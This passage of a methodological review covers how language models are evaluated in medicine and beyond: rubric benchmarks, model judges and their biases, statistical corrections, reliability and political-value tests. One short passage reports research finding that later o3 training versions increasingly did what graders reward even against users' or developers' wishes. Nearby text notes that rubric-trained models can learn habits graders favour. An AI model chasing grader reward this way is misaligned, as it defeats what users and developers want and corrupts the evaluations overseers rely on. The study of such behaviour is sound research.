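HealthBench covers many conversations with a few criteria each, whereas *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) covers five scenarios with 25 to 62 criteria each. Practising clinicians wrote difficult scenarios from their own specialties, such as a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. For each scenario, a clinician drafted an ideal answer, and the team broke it down into criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician reviewed every rubric. Clinicians then judged the answers of three models.

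| Scenario | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest in surgery | 62 | 29% | 37% | 49% |
| Digoxin poisoning | 25 | 60% | 46% | 64% |
| Kidney injury with salicylate poisoning | 25 | 47% | 45% | 65% |
| Ruptured aortic aneurysm | 30 | 42% | 57% | 45% |
| Pre-eclampsia with asthma and twins | 42 | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Mean | | 37% | 38% | 47% |

These are weighted pass rates, calculated by dividing the total weight of the criteria met by the total weight of all criteria. They don't indicate how the models would do on ordinary cases, because Ismail and colleagues kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60% on it. The researchers also acknowledge that five scenarios are too few to rank the models.

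Their main finding is an "inversion of clinical priority", in which the models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones. However, only ten criteria were trivial, and just one had a weight of 2. Among the other 173, importance made little difference. The models met 27–45% of the criteria with a weight of 3, 24–38% of those with a weight of 4, and 32–42% of those with a weight of 5. The gap probably reflects a difference between form and content, since the models met every criterion about style and seven of the eight about following instructions, but only 28–42% of those about reasoning and 39–45% of those about safety.

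All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria, and 33 of these came from the pre-eclampsia scenario. In the other four scenarios, they all missed the same 22 of 70 (31%). So many shared failures in one scenario suggest that its criteria depend on a single decision. The models treated the patient's asthma as ruling out labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Under the rubric, asthma was a relative contraindication, and the models had to weigh the drug's benefits against the risk to the patient's breathing.

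Ismail and colleagues support their standard with a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received intravenous labetalol during their hospital stay for the birth. Some clinicians therefore accept the risk, but most of these women did not receive the drug intravenously, so a cautious obstetrician could dispute how much the rubric should penalise avoiding it. Other shared failures are harder to defend. In the digoxin scenario, for example, every model stuck to the admission diagnosis of heart failure and failed to use a falling blood marker as evidence against continuing fluid overload.

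Ismail and colleagues also had the three models grade all the answers. The models agreed with the experts on 92.8–94.6% of 552 verdicts. The experts had marked 38% of the criteria as met, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed on 62%. If the model graders accepted answers at about the same rate as the experts, Scott's π was between 0.85 and 0.89, far above the agreement among HealthBench's physicians. Precise criteria, such as whether an answer names a certain drug interaction, may explain part of the difference. The procedure may also contribute, because the experts reconsidered a verdict when at least two of the models disagreed with it. If the agreement figures use the final verdicts, some of the agreement comes from experts who changed their minds.

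### Model raters and German physicians

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had several physicians grade the same answers, so a model grader can be compared with both an individual physician and a panel. They took 3,800 questions, each with one gap to fill, from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five language models answered the questions, producing 19,000 answers. For 80% of the questions, the researchers chose cards on which none of these five models had reproduced the stored answer word for word, because such answers are harder to grade.

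Ten physicians marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. They followed written rules for what counts as correct and used the stored answer as guidance. All ten graded the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians graded the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician stepped in when those two did not settle on a grade. Nine models then graded the same answers by the same rules.

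On the core questions, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time, with an average Cohen's κ of 0.612. A single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at a κ of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model rater, agreed with the majority of all ten at a κ of 0.694, so it did about as well as a typical physician on the panel. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616, and the small Gemma 3 4B reached only 0.327.

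Combining model judges helped very little. Philipp and colleagues searched for the panel of models whose majority vote agreed best with the physicians, and the best panel, which had five models, beat Gemini 3 Flash alone by 0.001. The models probably make some of the same errors, since a majority vote should have removed many of the errors if they were independent.

The models also rarely abstained from judging an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each, and five other models abstained on about 0.5% or less. A model may need to abstain less often than a neurologist grading a question about pregnancy, but Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of the core answers without abstaining on any of them. An evaluator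 who wants physicians to review doubtful verdicts therefore needs another way to find them, such as looking for answers on which models disagree.

### Self-preference, position and length

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own answers. To measure this, Philipp and colleagues took each answer that a judge had written as a student and compared that judge's verdict with the average verdict of judges from other model families. Because all the judges assessed the same answer, its quality cannot explain the difference.

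Four of the five models accepted their own answers more often than the outside raters did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4.4 points less often. Raters also accepted answers from a related model more often in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. These differences are large enough to change a ranking, because physicians put the best student model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.4 points ahead of the second, GPT-5 Nano.

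Some of the difference may be general leniency, since a rater that accepts too many answers from everyone will also accept too many of its own. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the rater's leniency towards unrelated models. If a rater is 10 points more lenient than other raters towards its own answers and 7 points more lenient towards those of unrelated models, only 3 points are self-preference. A model may also favour its own answers without recognising them. If it has learned the wrong cause for a disease, it will give that cause when answering and accept it when rating.

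The same concern applies to HealthBench, where an OpenAI model grades other OpenAI models. The regrading by Inspect Evals cannot rule it out, because GPT-4o mini also comes from OpenAI.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. It mainly affects pairwise comparisons, and the usual control is to show every pair in both orders. If a judge prefers a model's answers 60% of the time when they come first and 45% when they come second, order changes the result by 15 percentage points, and the average of 52.5% is a fairer estimate. Position bias can't arise when a grader sees one answer at a time, as in HealthBench. Philipp and colleagues put all five answers to a question in one prompt and told the raters to judge each independently, but did not measure whether an answer's position affected its grade.

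Length affects rubric scores even with a perfect grader. Each additional paragraph is another chance to meet a positive criterion, and only the negative criteria count against adding more. HealthBench Professional therefore reports length-adjusted scores, and *InclusionMed* did the same when it used the benchmark. The adjustment does not distinguish padding from thoroughness, so it may also penalise a reply that is long because the case is complicated.

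In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found no significant link between the length of a reply and how often physicians disagreed about it. Physicians may still mark longer replies unfairly, since two physicians can agree and both be swayed by length.

### What experts add, and how often they disagree

Experts contribute most when they write the criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites RubricBench, a test of rubrics, in which judges were about 27% more accurate with criteria written by experts than with criteria written by a language model. A physician who reads the whole answer can also notice a danger that no criterion covers, which a model checking one criterion at a time cannot report.

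But experts often disagree, and not only about AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall but only 48% for borderline abnormalities. Ismail and colleagues cite an emergency medicine benchmark in which physicians gave the same score for the final diagnosis in 52.6% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas examined why physicians disagree in HealthBench. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or due to chance. Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would therefore reduce disagreement very little. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on those in between.

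Physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation was ambiguous or left out information (28.0% of cases) than when the medical question itself was open (13.4%) or the conversation contained no uncertainty (13.2%). Benchmark developers can add the missing facts, unless the test is meant to show whether a model asks for them. But this would help only a little, because the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

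Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another biopsy study, in which pathologists who saw the same borderline samples twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the 81.8% comes from such inconsistency. If much of it does, more graders per case would make the scores more reliable. If physicians instead have stable but different opinions about good care, more graders would only show more clearly how they disagree.

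Model judges sometimes look more reliable than experts. In MedHELM, a collection of medical tests, scores from a panel of models agreed with clinicians' scores slightly more than the clinicians' scores agreed with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the difference to the models' consistency rather than better judgment.

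### Whether a rubric measures what it names

The best argument for rubrics is that they make the construct explicit. "Gives good advice about starting insulin" is vague, but a reader can examine the criteria behind it and object to any of them. Readers can dispute the labetalol criterion only because Ismail and colleagues wrote it down. A rubric can also show what a model got wrong. A low overall mark on the digoxin scenario would not have shown that the models failed to use a blood result that contradicted the admission diagnosis.

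An explicit construct can still be wrong. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians chose and weighted criteria without a transparent rationale or any formal link to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. This would make the criteria easier to justify, but it limits the test to situations that guidelines cover, and no single guideline may fully cover a patient who has asthma and pre-eclampsia and is expecting twins. The RubricBench result is another reason for caution about automatically generated criteria, though RubricBench did not test the method in *GAPS*.

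A rubric can also omit what matters most. A reply to the woman with diabetes could explain insulin well, advise her to stop taking her heart medicine, and still score 100%, because none of the four criteria covers other medicines. Messick would call this construct underrepresentation. An evaluator can look for it by having physicians rate the overall quality of the same replies without seeing the rubric. Replies with a high rubric score and a low overall rating should be reviewed, since either the rubric lacks a criterion or the physician reacted to something irrelevant.

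Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI wanted HealthBench scores to reflect real-world impact. The benchmark's conversations are closer to ordinary use than exam questions are. But its criteria are based on what physicians think a good reply contains, and a patient may ignore or misunderstand even an excellent reply.

Using rubrics to train models creates another problem, because the models can learn habits that rubrics in general reward. During training, a model writes many replies, a judge scores them against the criteria, and high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) describes a medical model trained this way and then tested on HealthBench. Its developers kept the training data separate from the benchmark,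 which prevents the model from memorising the test but not from learning habits such as listing every warning sign or always recommending a doctor.

OpenAI uses physicians' judgments both to measure its models and to improve them. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies and that their feedback becomes rubrics for the company's researchers. A separate panel of physicians compared the models' replies with ones that other physicians wrote without AI. Across 3,500 reviewed replies, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above the physicians'. This supports the HealthBench results, since the raters were people rather than a model. But if OpenAI trains its models to write what physicians rate highly, the panel's ratings are not fully independent evidence either.

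The training may have taught the model better medicine, better communication or just what graders look for, and any of these could raise its score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They found that later versions were more likely than earlier ones to do what they had been taught a grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers.

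An evaluator can check what a medical model has learned by having physicians who played no part in its training write new rubrics for new cases, keeping them secret, and using a judge model from another company. If most of the model's gain disappears, it had learned to satisfy the old rubrics or the old judge. A gain that remains is stronger evidence that the model gives better advice, though it could also come from a habit that physicians everywhere reward. Detecting such a habit requires a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text, such as whether patients who receive the advice take their medicine correctly.

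## How grading errors and small samples change the result

A score on open-ended questions is the share of answers that a grader accepted, which may differ from the share that were correct. A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. An evaluator who knows both rates can estimate how many answers were correct.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

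Let θ be the true share of correct answers and p the share that the grader accepts. The accepted answers include some of the correct ones and some of the wrong ones:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

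Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's answers. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the model's true accuracy is 0.55/0.85, or 64.7%. If the sensitivity is 0.98 and the specificity is 0.80, the true accuracy is 0.40/0.78, or 51.3%. Both judges grade about nine answers in ten correctly, so an agreement rate would not show that the first judge understates the model's accuracy and the second overstates it.

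The bias also depends on the accuracy of the model being tested. A lenient judge raises weak models' scores most, because they produce more wrong answers that it could accept. The second judge overstates any accuracy below about 91% and slightly understates any above it.

Grading errors of this kind can create a gap between a model's scores on open and closed questions. A program checks the letter chosen on closed questions, so usually only the open score depends on a fallible grader. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in both formats, and the judge of the open answers has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge will accept 65% of the open answers (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05), and the evaluator will report a 15-point gap even though the model did equally well in both formats.

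A lenient judge can hide a real drop in accuracy. If a model's true accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when the answer options are removed, a judge with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.60 will accept about 75% of the open answers, so the 20-point drop will look like 5 points.

### What a check of 50 verdicts leaves open

An expert checked only 50 verdicts from the judge that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, which leaves the size of their 31-point drop uncertain. The expert confirmed 24 of 25 acceptances (96%) and all 25 rejections. With samples this small, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 80% to 99% for acceptances and from about 87% to 100% for rejections.

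These two rates are not the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Nananukul and Kejriwal sampled answers by the judge's verdict, so the check estimates how often an accepted answer is correct, not how often the judge accepts a correct answer. The matching correction is

θ = p × (share of acceptances that are right) + (1 − p) × (share of rejections that are wrong).

With p at 50.9%, the ends of the two intervals put the true open score between about 41% and 57%, and the format gap between about 25 and 41 points. These ranges are somewhat wider than 95% intervals because they take the worst case for both rates at once. But the published interval of 30.1 to 32.6 points is too narrow, because it accounts only for the choice of questions. The check is evidence of a large drop, but it doesn't establish the size of the drop to within a few points.

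It also included at most five answers from any one model, which is too few to show whether the judge was stricter with some models than with others.

### When error rates differ between models

An evaluator can use one measurement of a judge's error rates to correct every model's score only if those rates are the same for each model's answers.

Suppose models A and B are both right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each. It rejects 95% of A's wrong answers but only 75% of B's, perhaps because B writes more confidently. The raw scores are 56% for A and 64% for B. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A gives 60% for A and about 69.4% for B. This correction fixes A's score but widens B's false lead from 8 points to 9.4.

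The lead grows because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The closer J is to 0, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem with real answers. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

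| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the better model 33 points behind. Measuring each model's error rates separately removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only the prediction-powered estimate, described in the next part, correctly put the better model ahead, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

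Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models. A large difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but sharing them can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero. Correcting the scores with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

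The same risk applies to medical comparisons, since judges in the German study by Philipp and colleagues mostly favoured their own answers. If an evaluator corrects such a judge's scores using error rates measured on other models' answers, the self-preference will remain and may grow.

### Correcting many machine verdicts with a few human ones

If experts must grade some answers anyway, the evaluator could report their verdicts alone, but a small sample gives a wide interval. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small human-labelled sample with machine verdicts on a much larger set. A later version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the machine verdicts get. For one model's accuracy, the procedure is:

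1. Collect the model's answers to all the questions and draw a random sample of n of them. Call the number of remaining answers N.
2. Have experts grade the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and have the judge grade every answer.
3. Compute three shares: H, the share of the sample that the experts accept; S, the share of the sample that the judge accepts; and L, the share of the remaining answers that the judge accepts.
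4. Estimate the accuracy as H + λ(L − S).
5. Set the weight λ to C / (V × (1 + n/N)), where C is the covariance between the experts' and the judge's verdicts in the sample, and V is the variance of the judge's verdicts.
6. For an interval, resample the labelled and unlabelled answers separately many times, repeat steps 3 to 5 on each resample, and take the middle 95% of the estimates.
7. For another model, start again with a labelled sample of that model's answers.

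Suppose physicians label 200 answers and accept 110 of them (55%). The judge accepts 101 of those 110 and 23 of the other 90, or 62% of the sample. It accepts 60% of another 10,000 answers. The judge's lower acceptance rate on the larger set suggests that the sample was slightly easier, so the estimate should be a little below 55%. Here λ is about 0.68, and the estimate is 55 + 0.68 × (60 − 62), or 53.6%. The margin of error shrinks from about 6.9 points with the physicians' labels alone to about 5.1. Without the judge, the physicians would have had to label about 365 answers to reach that margin.

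The gain is modest because the judge makes many mistakes. As J approaches 0, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. A poor judge therefore does little harm to this estimate, whereas it makes the sensitivity and specificity formula unstable. Lee and colleagues show that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, their correction can be more precise than the human labels alone only if both exceed about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

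They also give an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval below 10 points, but the corrected accuracy there is about zero, so the interval is cut off at zero. For a model that is right half the time, their formula gives an interval about 18 points wide with the same judge and 200 labels. A hospital that wants to detect a five-point difference will need a better judge or many more labels.

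Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to determine how good a judge must be for a prediction-powered estimate. As a rule of thumb, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too weak to use. The judge in the example above has a squared correlation of 0.46. Arawjo's software does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels.

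Arawjo's simulations also undermine the common practice of reporting high agreement with humans and then running significance tests on the raw verdicts. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a precise judge adds little noise, so even a small, consistent bias becomes statistically significant. Larger samples make this worse. If a judge's acceptance rate is 3 percentage points higher for one model because its answers are longer, a test on 10,000 answers from each of two equally good models will show a statistically significant difference.

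Arawjo warns against using the resampling in step 6 on tests with fewer than 100 items, because the resulting intervals are often miscalibrated. Fiedler uses it throughout, but on larger sets. The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers under test. If they come from an earlier test on which the model's accuracy was different, the estimate can be biased. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula in that case, because it remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

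Sending physicians only the answers on which several judges disagree is a good way to find mistakes. But those answers are harder than average, so the judge's error rate on them would overstate its overall error rate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind on AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, though newer versions relax this assumption. The simplest solution is to keep a random sample for the correction and review the disputed answers separately.

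### Low correlations between unreliable tests

Even a perfectly unbiased grader leaves random error in the scores, which weakens the correlation between two tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the systems tested rather than the luck of particular questions, graders or runs. The standard formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

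Suppose that, without random error, a closed test and an open one would correlate at 0.8 across models. If the closed test has a reliability of 0.9 and the open one 0.6, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.59. Someone who took 0.59 as the true correlation would overestimate how much the tests differ in what they measure.

By coincidence, Kim and Yoon also found a rank correlation of 0.59 between MedQA and clinical performance. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it applies only roughly here. If many of their clinical tasks were small and noisy, the underlying correlation could be well above 0.59, but if both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.95, it would be only about 0.62. A correlation between benchmarks is hard to interpret without the reliability of each.

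Human exams show why the correction matters. *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) examined the Computer Science and Chemistry exams of the American Advanced Placement programme, which offers university-level courses in schools. It used factor analysis to separate what the sections share from what is specific to each, and found that the free-response sections mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice ones. Rodriguez's correlations near 1 between the two formats were also corrected for measurement error.

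The correction barely changes the hospital study's correlation of −0.03, because dividing a number near zero by the square root of a plausible reliability leaves it near zero. With only seven models, chance is the bigger problem in that study. Underestimating reliability can also produce a corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible.

### Questions, graders and repeated runs

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the random error among its sources. An evaluator can then predict how reliable a different design would be. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies it to benchmarks with model judges. For comparisons between systems on the same questions, with the same graders, the error variance is

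σ²(system × question) / n_q + σ²(system × grader) / n_g + σ²(system × question × grader) / (n_q × n_g) + σ²(run) / (n_q × n_g × n_r),

where n_q, n_g and n_r are the numbers of questions, graders and runs. The first term arises because some systems happen to suit some questions. The second arises because some graders favour some systems. The third covers reactions of one grader to one system on one question, and the fourth covers verdicts that change when the grading is repeated. Reliability is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

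The first term does not contain n_g, so extra graders cannot reduce it. The table shows a hypothetical test in which the variance components are 25 for differences between systems, 150 for system × question, 4 for system × grader, and 60 for the last two components combined.

| Scenarios | Graders | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 46.0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 31.6 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 1 | 8.2 | 0.75 |
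| 50 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.88 |

With five scenarios, even an unlimited number of graders would raise the reliability only to 0.45. Fifty scenarios with one grader would be far more reliable, and would need 50 verdicts per system, the same number as five scenarios with ten graders.

The choice of scenarios also affects a model's absolute score. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 47% on the five scenarios written by Ismail and colleagues, but it would have averaged about 56% without the pre-eclampsia scenario. Adding more graders could not show which figure better represents difficult medical cases, even if they agreed on every criterion.

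Conversely, extra questions cannot remove a judge's preference for certain systems, because the second term does not contain n_q. Anand measured this with 350,000 verdicts on general-purpose benchmarks, using nine judges, three runs and, on the public benchmarks, 42 systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, scores from a single judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of prompts. The limit was 0.60 across all nine judges, one of which Anand had chosen for its weakness, and 0.798 across the six current ones. On the other three sets of prompts, a single judge could exceed 0.8 with enough prompts when only the six current judges were used.

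The grading method can matter more than the number of judges. Anand first used a general rubric with a scale from 0 to 5. Replacing it with MT-Bench's instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. The reference answers may have contributed, as the research on answer matching suggests, but Anand made all three changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

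Having judges choose the better of two answers raised the limit for a single judge to 0.986. It also introduced a large position bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Repeating the grading reduces only the last term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that one or two factors, most often the choice of judge, usually caused most of the variance, while further repetitions mattered much less. It recommends running a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in use, then spending the budget on reducing whatever causes the most error.

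Repeated runs can also fail to produce new judgments. In Anand's first attempt, the service that relayed requests to the judges had stored earlier responses and returned an identical copy for 99.8% of the repeated requests, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

Reliability also depends on which systems are compared. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four sets of prompts. A benchmark that easily separates a 2023 model from a 2026 one may be unable to rank the current leading models. Anand also collected 60 published improvements on judged benchmarks. The median improvement was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but none of the four benchmarks could reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.41 points.

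### What reliability costs

In human exams, free answers usually give less reliable scores than multiple-choice questions for the same time and money. A candidate can answer dozens of multiple-choice questions in the time it takes to write a few essays, so an essay score depends more on which questions came up. People must also grade the essays, and they may disagree about the marks. *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* (Wainer and Thissen, 1993) therefore considers how to combine the two kinds of score efficiently.

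The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length. If an hour of multiple choice has a reliability of 0.9 and an hour of essays has 0.6, candidates would have to write essays for six hours to reach 0.9.

The extra effort may also add little. In *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993) found that the free-response sections of Advanced Placement exams in Chemistry and United States History yielded little information beyond what the multiple-choice sections provided. Candidates could choose some of the free-response questions, and knowing which ones they chose was almost as informative as grading their answers.

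Like Rodriguez's correlations, these findings concern how well an exam ranks candidates, not whether they could produce the answers without options.

Model graders remove much of the cost of open-ended evaluation. An AI system can answer thousands of open questions, and a model can grade the answers in hours. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $18.85, excluding judging, to have twelve models each answer 2,576 questions without answer options. At that price, an evaluator can offset the lower reliability of each open-ended answer by asking many more questions.

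Even when grading is cheap, experts are still needed, at considerable expense, to check that the questions make sense without their answer options, write the reference answers or rubrics, and label a sample for the correction. Cheap grading also doesn't correct errors that every judge shares. If all the judges wrongly accept an outdated treatment, having ten of them grade 10,000 answers will give a precise but wrong score. On a fixed budget, it often makes sense to use one good judge on many varied cases and have experts check a random sample of its verdicts.

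### Releasing results question by question

Most of these calculations need the result for every question, which published averages don't contain. Readers who have only a model's closed and open scores can't run McNemar's test, estimate the variance components or check whether the judge favoured one model.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish item-level data by default, including each question, the exact input, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the version the model received, so readers can check whether two studies asked the same thing.

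In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all twelve models were marked wrong on the same 107 of 3,076 multiple-choice questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. The models may have shared a misconception, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. An average score would not show which questions need review. The researchers' later audit cast doubt on the keys to 125 questions, but removing those questions did not change the models' ranking.

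Every model's answers and the judge's verdicts are public, so another team can regrade the same answers with a different judge or have physicians label a larger random sample. Either would reduce the uncertainty about the format gap without running the twelve models again.

One objection to releasing such data is that published questions can end up in a model's training data. Another is that a common format requires work from many research groups. The proposal describes both problems as manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly validated scores. Hospitals also usually cannot publish their patients' notes, but they could release a table with a code for each case, each model's result, and the judge's and physicians' verdicts. Other researchers could then recalculate the correction and the reliability, though they could not check whether the cases were fair.

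## Open tests of claims about values, personality and professional work

When a medical question has a reference answer, an evaluator can subtract a model's score on the open version from its score on the closed version. This doesn't work for a question such as whether the rich pay too much tax, which has no reference answer. A claim that a model "leans left" or "is cautious" is about how it tends to respond or act, so an evaluator tests it by comparing the model's responses in different settings. The table shows three settings for testing a claim that a model is cautious with money.

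| Setting | What the model does | What can change the result without any change in caution |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Rates "I avoid unnecessary risks" from 1 to 5 | A habit of agreeing, or the wording of the statement |
| Free answer | Advises a saver in its own words | The framing of the request, or the grader's reading of the advice |
| Conduct | Manages an investment account | The instructions and tools, or a belief that the account is simulated |

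The same definition of a fragile claim applies here, except that the evaluator looks for responses that a system with the claimed disposition would not give, rather than for a lower score.

### Political values

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares forced choices with free answers on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

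The researchers found 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers, and only three checked robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt.

Röttger and colleagues also gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to choose. Four of the models never gave a valid answer. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most, answering 75.8% of the propositions validly. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 presented arguments for both sides. If a model doesn't take sides by default, its forced choice is weak evidence about its default values. It may still support a narrower claim about which way the model leans when forced to choose.

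The researchers then added increasingly forceful demands. In the mildest, they told the model to answer only with the label. In the strongest, they added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. One version of Mistral complied every time, while the two versions of GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A study that used a single forcing prompt would therefore fail to get valid answers from some models for reasons unrelated to politics.

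The researchers also tried ten wordings of the opening question on the two models that complied most often, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, but their positions within it varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". It gave similarly contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

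Finally, the researchers removed the options and asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post expressing an opinion on the proposition. They still told the models to take a clear stance, so this comparison changed the format without also allowing neutral answers. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched the researchers' on 199 of the 200 texts they checked.

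On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

Röttger and colleagues report that the free answers were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. The one-way pattern suggests the simpler explanation that the models tended to agree when picking a label and to disagree when writing an essay. They also mention a general tendency to disagree in the open setting. Such a tendency would look like a political shift whenever the affected propositions mostly lean the same way politically.

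The evidence for an economic shift is also weak. If each of GPT-3.5's 19 switches and Mistral's 23 belongs to only one scale, the published percentages fit only one set of counts. By those counts, 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 economic switches and 7 of Mistral's 10 went to the right, and splits this uneven would often occur by chance. On the social scale, 9 of Mistral's 13 switches and 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 went in the libertarian direction. The GPT-3.5 result is harder to attribute to chance.

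An evaluator can distinguish an opinion from a habit of agreeing by also testing the reverse of each proposition. A model with a settled view that the rich pay too much tax should reject the statement that they pay too little, whereas a model that habitually agrees would accept both. Hartmann and colleagues, one of the 12 earlier teams, tried a negated version of the multiple-choice test. GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant but looked substantially more centrist, so the original wording may have exaggerated its position.

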